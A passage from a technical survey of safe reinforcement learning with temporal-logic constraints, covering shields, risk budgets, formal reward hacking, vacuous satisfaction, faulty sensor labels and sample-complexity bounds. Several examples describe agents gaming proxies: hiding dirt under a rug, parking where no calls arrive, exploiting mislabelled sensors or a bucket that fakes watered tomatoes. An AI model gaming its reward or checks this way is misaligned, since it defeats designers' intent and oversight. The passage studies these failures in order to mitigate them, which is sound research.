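Goodall and Belardinelli consider equal step budgets too conservative in practice. They describe another rule that keeps a running budget and subtracts only the immediate risk of violation at each step. As described, this rule can exceed the original budget when harm is delayed. Suppose a shortcut has a 10% chance of landing the robot in a ditch, from which it slides into water at the next step half the time. The shortcut's total risk of violation is 5%, but its immediate risk is zero. A robot that starts with a budget of 0.06 and avoids the ditch therefore still has 0.06 for the next shortcut.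 If it tries three of these shortcuts, it fails about 14% of the time. The budget shield described above prevents this because the robot must assign a budget of at least 0.5 to the ditch, which leaves it a budget of only 0.011 if it stays on the path.

### What the agent must know, and when it is safe

Goodall and Belardinelli offer three versions of their method, which differ in how they calculate risk.

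| Version | Source of the risk calculation | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The true transition probabilities | From the first episode |
| Model-based | Probabilities estimated from the agent's experience | With a stated confidence, after enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | A risk estimate learned directly, without a model | In the limit of endless training |

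All three assume that if an action is too risky, this becomes apparent within a known number of steps. A car that brakes too late, for example, will crash within a few seconds. In the exact version, the agent knows the probabilities but still has to learn the reward.

For 100 states, a horizon of 10 steps and an error of at most 0.01 in the estimated risk, the model-based guarantee requires about 100 million visits to each state-action pair, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This includes the dangerous actions, which a working shield would prevent the agent from trying. Designers could use a simulator for this stage, as with the robust shields.

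The model-free guarantee likewise requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Early in training, the backup policy and the risk estimate are both unreliable, so the shield can let dangerous actions through or replace them with actions that are no safer.

The experiments compared RECREG with ProbShield, which also needs the true probabilities. Each cell in the table gives the share of safe episodes, followed by the average return. The model-free column uses the results labeled only "RECREG", which by elimination come from the model-free version.

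| Task and required safety | Exact | ProbShield | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, 0.96 | 0.951 / −21.4 | 0.990 / −26.0 | 0.985 / −22.9 | 0.961 / −21.7 |
| Bridge crossing, 0.95 | 1.000 / 1.00 | 0.978 / 0.93 | 0.998 / 1.00 | 0.998 / 1.00 |
| Grid with bombs, 0.99 | 0.997 / 26.3 | 0.985 / 19.0 | 0.996 / 23.2 | 0.979 / 26.5 |
| Small Pacman, 0.99 | 0.997 / 1.00 | 0.993 / 0.97 | 0.984 / 0.06 | 0.894 / 0.91 |

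The exact version got more reward than ProbShield in all four tasks, although in theory ProbShield permits better policies. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to ProbShield's larger action space, which grows with the number of actions and possible next states and makes learning harder. An agent can therefore lose more reward because a permissive shield is hard to learn with than because a stricter shield rules out better policies.

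The exact version's 0.951 in the streaming task and ProbShield's 0.985 in the grid are slightly below the required levels, but within about one reported margin of error. In Pacman, the model-free agent clearly failed, with about 11 unsafe episodes per hundred where one was allowed. The model-based agent was much safer, but it received almost no reward.

These figures are averages over the last 100 episodes of each of ten training runs. They exclude violations from earlier in training, when the model-free version has no guarantee and is likely to be least safe.

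For tasks with camera images, Goodall and Belardinelli combine the method with DreamerV3, a learner that trains a neural network to predict what will happen next. The shield simulates 512 futures for each proposed action and counts how many lead to a violation. In Seaquest, one rule required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shield reduced the violation rate from about 18 to 2.5 per 10,000, with no loss of reward. In a simulated driving task with hazards, the violation rate fell from 0.056 to 0.005, but the return also fell, from 22.2 to 17.3.

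The theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to these results, even if the network's predictions are accurate. The shield allowed a risk of 0.01 at every step, and an episode of Seaquest can last 27,000 steps. The allowed risks therefore add up to as much as 270, but the theorem requires a total below 1.

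## What can still be exploited under each method?

Maximising probability, setting a threshold, ranking and shielding all remove the extra reward for wide clearance that leads a robustness-trained courier to take the open route. But these methods still depend on the formula and the labels. If the formula leaves out part of what the designer wants, or a sensor misses water on the floor, the agent can count as meeting the requirement and still do the wrong thing. With a threshold, ranking or shield, the agent also maximises a task reward, which can be wrong too.

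### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward, which the agent trains on, with a true reward, which measures what the designer wants. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be a policy's expected returns under the two rewards. The rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that:

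J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the proxy, moving from π to π′ raises the score but makes the result worse. If the policy set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot never chooses at random whether to clean a room, because any plan with a higher proxy score then cleans at least as many rooms as a plan with a lower score.

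The second proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans the attic and the kitchen, the proxy score is 1 and the true value is 2. If it instead cleans the attic and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom, the average proxy score rises to 1.5 and the average true value falls to 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any set of policies that contains an open subset. Roughly, this means the set includes a policy whose action probabilities can all shift a little without the policy leaving the set. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same way or if one of them gives every policy the same return. This restriction doesn't hold for finite sets, such as the set of all deterministic policies. For any reward on a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable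 proxy that ranks the policies differently without giving them all the same return.

The theorem has consequences for each use of a formula:

- **Maximising probability:** Suppose one product MDP contains the monitors of two formulas with deadlines, the one the designer wrote and the one the designer meant. Each satisfaction probability is then the expected return of a reward. Unless the two formulas rank all policies alike, or every policy satisfies one of them equally often, some change of policy makes the written formula more likely to hold and the intended one less likely.
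- **Threshold or ranking with slack:** If some policy exceeds the required probability, small changes to it are also allowed. The theorem therefore applies to the task reward within the allowed set.
- **Shield:** Removing actions leaves a smaller MDP, in which the agent can still mix the remaining actions freely. The theorem applies to that MDP.
- **Strict ranking:** The allowed set can shrink to a single policy, such as the railed route. The agent then has no room to exploit the task reward, but the task reward also has no influence.

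The courier with a threshold of 0.95 shows how hacking can occur within a constraint. Suppose the task reward measures speed, but the designer also cares about the staff who work on the open floor. The true values of the routes are 5 for railed, 8 for middle and 6 for open. The middle route and the best random draw both meet the threshold, but moving from the first to the second raises the task reward from 5 to 6.67 and lowers the true value from 8 to 5.44.

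Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is strict, because it treats a tiny loss the same as a disastrous one and counts pairs of policies that a learner may never encounter. A hackable reward therefore doesn't prove that hacking will happen. They conclude that designers should limit the set of possible policies, limit how hard the agent optimises, or use something other than a reward, such as constrained reinforcement learning. A constraint helps by excluding bad policies, but it doesn't make the remaining reward unhackable.

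### Does a constraint help if the task reward is wrong?

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, argues that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a misspecified reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the designer generally has to revise it. In the second, the agent exploits a bug or an omission in the environment, and the designer can usually fix the bug or add a constraint. On this account, a temporal-logic constraint is better suited to the second kind.

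For example, suppose the courier's task reward counts the metres it drives, as a stand-in for work done. The courier can drive in circles until shortly before the deadline and then deliver a dry parcel. This satisfies the formula, which doesn't restrict battery use, but wastes most of the battery.

The reply is that the constraint still limits the harm that the formula covers. Suppose a run that satisfies the formula is worth at least a to the designer, and any other run is worth at least b, which is lower. If the satisfaction probability is at least p, the expected value is at least

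p × a + (1 − p) × b

whatever the task reward is. Let a wasteful but successful delivery be worth 1 and a failed one −20. The expected value is then at least −1.1 for a threshold of 0.90, −0.05 for 0.95 and 0.79 for 0.99. Without a constraint, a faulty task reward could make the agent fail in every run, for an expected value of −20. A fixed penalty has the same weakness if the task reward is large enough.

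The designer can raise a by adding clauses to the formula, such as a minimum battery level at the end of the run, but this only works for problems the designer has thought of. The bound also depends on b, because a limit on how often failures happen doesn't limit how bad they are.

Singha proposes to deal with the faulty reward directly, by giving it less weight where several value estimates disagree or where human ratings vary. She also suggests combining this method with constraints. In tests with simulated human raters, she reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents. The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where the estimates and ratings disagree most, so it would do little to stop the courier from circling if every rater agreed that more metres meant more work.

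### Policies that pass a test by luck

A designer can't observe a satisfaction probability and has to estimate it from a limited number of runs. A threshold on this estimate is a proxy for a threshold on the true probability, and selecting among many policies can exploit the difference by favoring policies whose estimates are too high.

Suppose a designer has 100 policies, each with a true satisfaction probability of 0.90, and tests each on 100 runs. To meet a threshold of 0.95, a policy may fail at most 5 times. Each policy has a 5.8% chance of doing so, so on average about 6 pass by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is 99.7%. The designer then picks the policy with the highest task reward among those that passed, and it fails in 10% of runs on average, twice the rate the threshold allows.

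The problem remains even if half the policies are good. Suppose 50 good policies have a true satisfaction probability of 0.97 and a task reward of 5, and 50 bad ones have a probability of 0.90 and a reward of 10. About 46 good policies and 3 bad ones pass, so 94% of those that pass are good. But there is a 95% chance that at least one bad policy passes, and the designer then picks a bad one for its higher reward.

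This can happen without any agent intending it or even knowing about the test. The same selection occurs when an engineer saves many versions of a policy during training and keeps the one with the highest reward among those that seem to meet the constraint.

New test runs expose most of these mistakes. A policy with a true satisfaction probability of 0.90 has a 5.8% chance of passing a second test of 100 runs. If the first test had used 1,000 runs per policy, the chance that any of the 100 unsuitable policies passed would have been well below one in a thousand. But the final test must stay separate from the selection, because if the designer keeps testing new candidates on it, one will eventually pass by luck.

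A learned estimate of the constraint can introduce a systematic error that more runs don't remove. *IR³* (2026) applies constraints to language models trained on human feedback. It splits a learned reward into a "clean" part and a part attributed to hacking, and one of its methods uses an adaptive multiplier to keep the expected hacking part below a ceiling. The paper claims that hacking stays below this ceiling at convergence, but at best the guarantee covers the learned estimate of hacking. The multiplier doesn't respond to a new exploit unless the exploit raises that estimate.

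### Satisfying a formula without doing the task

Suppose a service robot has to answer every call within a minute, written G(*call* → F≤60 *answer*), with one step per second. People call it by walking up to within two metres. If the robot waits in the lobby, it answers every call on time in 97% of runs. If it parks in the basement, nobody calls it, so the formula holds in every run. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and how strongly training favours it depends on the method.

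A graded reward uses robustness, which for "if A then B" is the larger of the margin by which A fails and the margin by which B holds. A robot that stays 30 metres from everyone has a margin of 28 metres for "no call". If answering a call well gives a margin of half a metre, the robot gets far more reward by staying away, and the reward rises with distance.

**Probability and strict ranking.** A robot that maximizes satisfaction probability parks in the basement, where the probability is 1, rather than in the lobby, where it is 0.97. Adding a task reward for answering calls doesn't change this if satisfaction is strictly ranked above reward.

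**Threshold.** With a threshold of 0.95, the robot may wait in either place, so its choice depends on the task reward. It waits in the lobby if rewarded for answering calls and in the basement if rewarded for saving energy. With a threshold of 0.98, it can wait in the lobby in at most two thirds of runs and has to hide in the basement in the rest.

If something outside the robot's control, such as a slow lift, could make an answer late, a worst-case shield keeps the robot out of the lobby, which forces it to satisfy the formula vacuously. A shield with a risk budget of 0.05 would let the robot enter.

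A stricter threshold or a more reliable shield can therefore make vacuous satisfaction more likely. The designer could add the clause F *answer*, which requires at least one answered call, but the robot could then answer one call and go to the basement. A task reward for every answered call works better, if the method lets that reward influence the robot's behavior.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* proposes a test for vacuity in trained policies. One example uses FrozenLake, a grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The formula also contains the clause G(*act* → F *reset*), which requires the agent to visit a reset square after any visit to an activation square. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One visits the activation square and later the reset square, while the other avoids the activation square. Both have the same satisfaction probability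 and task return.

The test replaces *reset* with "false", which turns the clause into "never visit the activation square". If a successful run still satisfies the changed formula, the original clause made no difference to that run. The vacuity score is the share of successful runs that still satisfy the changed formula. It is 0 for a policy that follows the first path and 1 for a policy that follows the second.

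The environment can force a high vacuity score, so a high score doesn't prove that the learner avoided the task. The paper therefore calculates the lowest vacuity score that any policy can have at the required satisfaction probability. In FrozenLake this minimum is 0, so the environment didn't force any policy to score 1. The paper lists FrozenLake as a case in which the type of training reward affected vacuity among policies with similar satisfaction and return. In a taxi task, every type of reward led to the same result, which the paper attributes to the environment.

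The paper proves that it can be misleading to weaken the clause, retrain the agent and compare the two policies, although this would be a simpler experiment. A policy that is certain to satisfy the stricter formula is also certain to satisfy the weaker one, so it is optimal for both training rewards. If the two trained policies differ, the learner may just have picked different policies among equally good ones.

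A formula can also miss the designer's intention without being vacuous. In the Absent Supervisor task, the shortest path to the goal crosses a punishment cell, but the agent loses reward there only when a supervisor is present. The designer wants the agent to always avoid the cell. An agent that has to satisfy "never receive a punishment" can cross it whenever the supervisor is away. The correct formula would be "never enter the cell", which each method could use.

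### Labels that are wrong

*Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied labelling errors by training agents with perfect labels and then, with a chosen probability, changing one randomly selected item in each label. Li and colleagues describe the results as evidence that existing reward-machine algorithms are brittle.

Random labeling errors can make a trained agent less reliable, and if the labels also determine the reward, the agent can learn to wait for an error. If the sensor wrongly reports *depot* in 1% of steps, a robot that stands still for 300 steps has a 95% chance of a recorded success for F *depot*. With an "always" formula, errors can instead produce false violations. A sensor that wrongly reports *wet* in 1% of steps records a violation in 95% of dry 300-step runs.

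In Li and colleagues' kitchen task, an agent had to make sure that three chores were done before it left the house. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done at the start, but the agent couldn't see whether it was done from outside the kitchen. Like the robots that kept digging in one cell, one version of the agent counted every step as a new chance that the chore was done, so after ten steps its belief that each chore was done had risen to 98%. The agent exploited this by wandering around outside the kitchen until it was nearly certain that all the chores were done, and it never cleaned anything.

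A version that rounded its guesses solved the kitchen task because it rounded the one-in-three chance down to "not done" and went in to check. The driving agent reversed through red lights because it likewise rounded a less-than-even chance of a red light down to zero. Whether rounding is safe therefore depends on the direction of the error. In Li and colleagues' earlier experiments, rounding worked well when all errors were small but failed whenever one was large enough to change a label.

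Their best method estimates the monitor's state directly from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated observations share the same error. It performed about as well as an agent with the true labels. But training the estimator required histories labelled with the true monitor states, and each new formula needs a new estimator. In two of the tasks, they kept training their labelling models on data from the agent's own runs. Key facts remained uncertain because the camera couldn't see them, which more data can't fix.

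Parac and colleagues account for the sensor's error rate when interpreting its output. The correction can be large. If the robot gets coffee in 1% of steps and the sensor is right 95% of the time, a report of *coffee* is true only 16% of the time. Their method, Prob-IRM, also learns the reward machine itself from these uncertain labels, giving less weight to less certain histories. Its agents performed about as well as agents with handcrafted machines. But in their formal setup, the agent also receives a signal from the environment when it achieves its goal, so it has something reliable to learn from.

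The most dangerous errors are those that the agent can cause or seek out. Suppose the courier discovers a fourth route, with a task reward of 12, through a steam-filled tunnel where its sensor can't detect water. Only 30% of runs through the tunnel actually satisfy the formula, but according to the labels, 99.5% do.

- An agent that maximises the measured satisfaction probability takes the tunnel, because 0.995 is higher than the railed route's 0.99.
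- An agent under a strict ranking takes it for the same reason.
- An agent with a threshold of 0.95 takes it because it meets the threshold and has the highest task reward.
- A shield that estimates risk from the recorded labels allows it.

The threshold should have limited failures to five per hundred runs, but the courier robot now fails in seventy. A shield could prevent this if it had a map of the water in the tunnel and tracked the robot's position with another sensor. The shield's protection would come from this independent information, which the designer could also use to correct the labels for any other method.

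Testing the sensor beforehand helps only if the test covers the policy the agent learns. If the labels misjudge at most a fraction δ of a policy's runs, the policy's true satisfaction probability is at most δ below the measured probability. On the three original routes, δ might be 0.001, but in the tunnel it is about 0.7, and training leads the agent to the tunnel because the labels are wrong there.

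In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested agents in a grid world where they had to water tomatoes that dry out at random, but a bucket made every cell look like a watered tomato. A standard learner exploited the bucket. A formula such as "keep returning to a state where all tomatoes are watered" wouldn't have prevented this, because its labels would be based on the same false observations.

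When the agent receives an unexpected reward, their defence simulates further training with and without that experience. It discards the experience if including it would lead to a policy that scores worse by the agent's current estimates. Across seven tasks, agents with this defence performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The defence first needs data without any hacking, so that the agent's estimates reflect the intended task. In the tomato task, the researchers also gave it a model of the environment that the bucket didn't affect. Like the courier's shield, the defence relied on information that the agent couldn't corrupt.

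### A "constrained" agent in a cleaning grid world

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests whether a constraint can stop an agent from exploiting a sensor. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, where four cells contain dirt and one is a disposal bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover the dirt with a rug. The sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so the robot can reach the maximum score of 24 by either removing the dirt or hiding it.

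| Result of the final policy | Trained on the sensor | Trained on the sensor with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Dirt delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Covering actions | 2 | 0 |

The first agent clearly exploited the proxy, nearly reaching the highest score without delivering anything. The second agent did better, but the experiment is weak evidence for constraints.

Osei trained the second agent with a fixed penalty of 2 for each unit of cost, with no threshold or adjustable multiplier, so the cost was not a constraint. The cost counts each covering action and any dirt the robot is still carrying at the end. Osei chose these because they are the only two ways to exploit the sensor in this grid world.

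She proves that the total gain in the sensor score always equals the number of deliveries plus the total cost. She presents this as a strength, because the cost then measures the gap between the sensor and the true goal exactly. But it also means that the training reward nearly contained the true goal. Leaving aside discounting and a bonus for moving towards the next target, the agent's total reward was

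deliveries + cost − 2 × cost = deliveries − cost

A designer who can measure this cost can subtract it from the sensor gain to get the number of deliveries. The experiment therefore doesn't test the harder case, in which the designer doesn't know what the agent might exploit.

The two agents differed in more than the penalty. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the level of the first agent. This suggests that the penalty alone didn't teach the agent to deliver dirt. Osei reports one final policy for each agent, both on the same layout, so the results may also depend on that layout or on chance.

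Osei's reported numbers are also doubtful. She states that the second agent neither covered nor abandoned any dirt, but gives its total cost as 1. If no dirt was covered, this cost must come from a unit that the robot picked up and never delivered. She also reports a gain of 2 for the first agent, but its score of 23 is 3 above the starting score of 20.

Osei also derives a guarantee for a true constraint. If the total cost can't exceed K, the number of deliveries is at least the sensor gain minus K in every episode. She didn't train an agent under this constraint. A robot that does nothing would satisfy the guarantee, because its sensor gain is zero.

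### Which gaps remain open

The table covers each method only when it works as intended. It does not cover, for example, an agent that has come to rely on a shield and loses the protection if someone switches the shield off.

| Method | Score and satisfaction | Formula and intention | Labels and world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded reward | Open. Extra margin or partial credit can outweigh failures. | Open. The agent can earn more by avoiding the situation that the formula is about. | Open. The agent gains from false successes and from exaggerated margins. |
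| Probability to maximise | Closed if the reward matches the satisfaction probability. Discounting and partial credit can reopen it. | Open. The agent prefers vacuous satisfaction whenever it is more reliable than doing the task. | Open. The agent gains by going where the labels wrongly show success. |
| Constraint | Closed if the constraint limits the true probability. The agent can use up the permitted failures, and unsuitable policies can pass tests by luck. | Open. Above the threshold, the task reward decides whether the agent does the task or avoids it. | Open. The threshold limits recorded failures, and a higher task reward can draw the agent to places where the labels miss them. |
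| Higher-ranked objective | Closed up to the slack, if the estimates are accurate. | Open. Without slack, the task reward can't make up for even a slightly lower chance of satisfaction. | Open. A small false advantage in satisfaction overrides any task reward. |
| Shield | Closed for safety formulas if the model is correct, up to any permitted risk. | Open. A worst-case shield can force the agent to avoid the task. | Open if the shield depends on the faulty labels. Independent sensors or a correct map can close it. |

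## What does each method cost in samples, prior knowledge and reward?

Most guarantees for probability maximisers, constraints and rankings hold only in the limit of infinite training. A bound on the number of training steps would be more useful, but for formulas without a deadline, no such bound is possible unless the designer has some prior knowledge of how the environment behaves.

### Why rare events defeat any fixed number of samples

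Yang and colleagues prove this for PAC guarantees. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and an error rate δ, and the learned policy's satisfaction probability must be within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm must achieve this in every environment, using a number of samples that grows at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They show that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary (for example, a formula with a deadline).

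The proof compares two environments. For example, a robot might have two buttons and have to satisfy the formula F *depot*. Each press of one button takes the robot to the depot with probability p, and each press of the other drops it into a pit with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The environments differ only in which button does which.

A robot reaches the depot with probability 1 if it keeps pressing the right button, and never if it keeps pressing the wrong one. Until a press has an effect, the robot can only guess which environment it is in. If each press has an effect with probability p, the chance that at least one of N presses does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is one in a million, the robot learns which environment it is in about 1% of the time after 10,000 presses. In the other 99% of cases, any rule for guessing is right at most half the time in at least one of the environments.

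The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the number of samples:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, this is about 230 samples if p is 0.01, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Both cases have the same number of states and actions, so those counts can't determine how many samples are enough.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary. Each of these formulas has an infinite run whose outcome a late event can still reverse. For example, a run that stays dry forever satisfies G ¬*wet*, but a single wet step at any point would violate the formula. Yang and colleagues label the two environments so that the robot stays on such a run until a button has an effect.

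A deadline removes the problem because very rare events then hardly matter. If the robot has to reach the depot within 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds in only about one run in 10,000, so a wrong guess lowers the satisfaction probability by at most about 0.0001. Without a deadline, a wrong guess lowers it from 1 to 0.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on the two-button problem with five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the algorithms needed more samples as p got smaller. They call this growth exponential, but each value of p was a constant fraction of the previous one, so growth proportional to 1/p would look the same.

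### Constraints, rankings and shields face the same limit

Suppose the designer requires F *depot* to hold with probability 0.95. Pressing the buttons at random gets the robot to the depot only half the time, so it has to find the right button. An algorithm that could guarantee meeting the threshold could therefore tell the two environments apart, which the theorem rules out. A ranking has the same problem, because the task reward counts only once the satisfaction probability is close to its maximum.

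A shield avoids the problem only if the designer knows which button can open the pit and encodes this in the abstraction. A worst-case shield for G ¬*pit* then blocks that button from the first step, whatever the value of p. If the designer doesn't know, the abstraction has to allow for either button opening the pit, so the shield can't guarantee that either is safe.

There are several ways around the theorem, each with its own drawback.

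| Change | Guarantee | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add a deadline | PAC for the new formula | The monitor needs a clock, and the deadline may not suit the task |
| Discount later steps | Probably PAC for the discounted objective, as Yang and colleagues conjecture | Late events hardly count, so the policy may do badly on the original formula |
| Supply a lower bound on the transition probabilities | PAC for the original formula | The bound has to be correct, and a low one requires many samples |
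| Report the tolerance reached so far | A confidence interval for the original formula | The interval may be too wide to be of any use |
| Accept convergence in the limit | An optimal policy eventually | The designer doesn't know when to stop |

As with the robust shields, an agent that knows a lower bound on the transition probabilities can rule out unseen outcomes. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.01, any given one will appear within 299 tries at least 95% of the time. If the bound is one in a million, the same 95% chance requires about 3 million tries.

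A bound that is too high gives false confidence. If the designer assumes a bound of 0.01 but a gate on the patrol route fails on average once in a million steps, the agent would probably rule out this failure after 299 tries. A robot that then patrolled for a million steps would have a 63% chance of encountering it.

Convergence in the limit often requires a discount factor close to 1. According to Kazemi and colleagues, this can make the values of good and bad actions so similar over long horizons that a neural network can't distinguish them. Their average-reward method needs no discount factor, and they have extended its guarantee to some environments in which the agent can't return to every state.

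### A PAC algorithm that needs the recurrence time

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) replaces the lower bound with a recurrence time, T. A run in a finite environment eventually settles into a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps within which a run visits every state in such a set twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. The algorithm, ω-PAC, needs a T that is long enough for every policy that chooses its action from the current product state. In the two-button problem, when p is one in a million and ε is 0.05, T is about 3 million.

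The algorithm builds a model of the product MDP as it learns:

1. Treat every action as unknown until the agent has tried it k times in that state. In the model, an unknown action leads straight to success.
2. Compute the best policy for this optimistic model.
3. Follow the policy for T steps in the real environment and update the model.
4. Stop when the policy can no longer reach an unknown action within T steps.

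The optimism in the first step makes the agent explore by making unknown actions look attractive. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's satisfaction probability is within 6ε of the best. The sample bound is proportional to |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid where a robot had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product MDP had 12 states and four actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula for k requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state, or up to 3.4 billion in total. Training took about 40 minutes. The theorem guaranteed only that the policy was within 0.30 of the best, with 90% confidence. But every policy they observed was optimal, and they suggest that k may be larger than necessary.

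A designer who doesn't know T can calculate an upper limit from the lowest transition probability, p_min:

T ≤ 2|S| log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|)

For this grid, p_min is 0.2 and the limit is about 22 billion steps, while the true recurrence time is 19 steps. Because the sample bound grows with the cube of T, a guarantee based on p_min alone has little practical use even for 12 states.

### Limiting the losses during learning

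A PAC guarantee for the final policy doesn't limit how many episodes fail during learning. In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024) bound the regret, which is the total shortfall in satisfaction probability over K episodes compared with the best policy. They prove that the regret grows roughly in proportion to √K, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. If the constant were 1, the agent would lose about 100 successes in the first 10,000 episodes and about 1,000 in the first million.

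In each episode, the agent calculates an interval for every transition probability, assumes the most favourable values in these intervals and follows the best policy for those values. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or a time limit. If the agent reaches a state from which it can't succeed, it returns to the start. For a general LTL formula, the agent first learns which transitions are possible, which requires knowing p_min. It then treats the sets of states where it can satisfy the formula forever as the goal.

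The reset assumption is serious for a physical robot, because the agent learns partly by entering states it should avoid. The regret bound limits these failures but doesn't prevent them.

Majumdar and colleagues tested their agent on a grid with 16 free cells surrounded by walls, where each move succeeded 90% of the time. The agent found an optimal policy within the first few episodes. On a smaller grid, it converged much faster than ω-PAC. They think this is because their agent uses new data in every episode, while ω-PAC waits until it has enough samples of an action.

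The proven bound is much weaker than these results. If the time limit on the 16-cell grid never exceeds 20 steps and δ = 0.1, the bound's largest term alone stays above 0.1 per episode until the agent has completed more than 37 billion episodes. The bound also covers the average of all the policies so far, so the latest policy could be worse.

In the experiments, the agent also knew in advance which transitions were possible. Majumdar and colleagues describe their algorithm for learning these transitions as polynomial, but its sample bound contains p_min raised to the power of the number of states. For this grid, with 17 states and a p_min of 0.1, one factor in the bound exceeds 10¹⁷. A designer with a floor plan would do better to supply the possible transitions directly.

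### Why meeting a threshold exactly costs more

With a constraint, the number of samples needed can also depend on whether the learned policy must meet the threshold exactly or only approximately. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) compares the two cases for discounted rewards, assuming a simulator that can sample any action in any state. In both cases, the policy's reward must be within ε of the best. Relaxed feasibility also allows the policy to miss the threshold by up to ε, while strict feasibility requires it to meet the threshold.

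| Goal | Samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| No constraint | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Relaxed feasibility | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Strict feasibility | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and γ is the discount factor. The Slater constant ζ is the constraint's slack, or how far the safest policy exceeds the threshold. The courier's safest route has a satisfaction probability of 0.99, so a threshold of 0.95 leaves a slack of 0.04. This ζ is unrelated to the one in Hahn and colleagues' reward scheme.

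A relaxed constraint requires almost no extra samples, but a strict one multiplies the number needed by 1/((1 − γ)ζ)², where (1 − γ)ζ is the slack as a share of the highest possible constraint value. A strict constraint therefore takes 625 times as many samples if this share is 4%, and 10,000 times as many if it is 1%. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, a strict constraint with 4% slack raises the number of samples from 400 million to 250 billion.

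For example, suppose the courier knows the task reward of each route but has to estimate the satisfaction probabilities from trial runs. If an estimate can be wrong by 0.01, a policy with an estimated probability of 0.95 may have a true probability of only 0.94. To be sure of 0.95, the courier has to aim for an estimated 0.96, which means taking the open route less often. The table shows how many trial runs it takes to estimate a probability near 0.95 to within a given margin, with 95% confidence.

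| Safety margin | Trial runs | Probability to aim for | Best task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 200 | 0.98 | 4.67 |
| 0.01 | 1,800 | 0.96 | 6.00 |
| 0.003 | 20,000 | 0.953 | 6.47 |
| 0.001 | 180,000 | 0.951 | 6.60 |

If a satisfaction probability of 0.94 is acceptable, the designer can aim for 0.95 and get a reward of 6.67 with about 1,800 trial runs. Getting close to that reward while requiring a probability of at least 0.95 takes about 180,000 trial runs.

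The slack limits how large the margin can be. With a threshold of 0.95, a margin above 0.04 rules out every route. With a threshold of 0.98, a margin of 0.01 leaves only the railed route.

Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm works similarly. It samples every action in every state equally often, builds a model from the samples and applies the multiplier method to the model. For strict feasibility, it tightens the threshold to allow for estimation errors. For relaxed feasibility, it loosens the threshold so that estimation errors don't exclude the best policy.

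The bound for strict feasibility has a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In the worst-case example, an error of ε(1 − γ)ζ in the constraint value is enough to make the best policy appear to violate the constraint, and the alternatives earn about ε less.

The algorithm needs the value of the slack ζ, which it can estimate to within a factor of two from additional samples. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) notes that ζ is hard to estimate in practice. Any positive lower bound on ζ also works, but a smaller bound requires more samples.

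Later papers find a similar dependence on slack in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) does not assume a simulator, so the agent must learn by acting. Its bounds for episodes of H steps are SAH³/ε² for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers long-run average rewards, and its bound for strict feasibility also contains 1/ζ².

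The episodic bounds are the most relevant to formulas with deadlines. For these formulas, S is the number of states in the product MDP, which includes the clock. The bounds allow for a constraint reward at every step, so they may be pessimistic when the agent receives a satisfaction score only once per run.

### How much reward each method gives up

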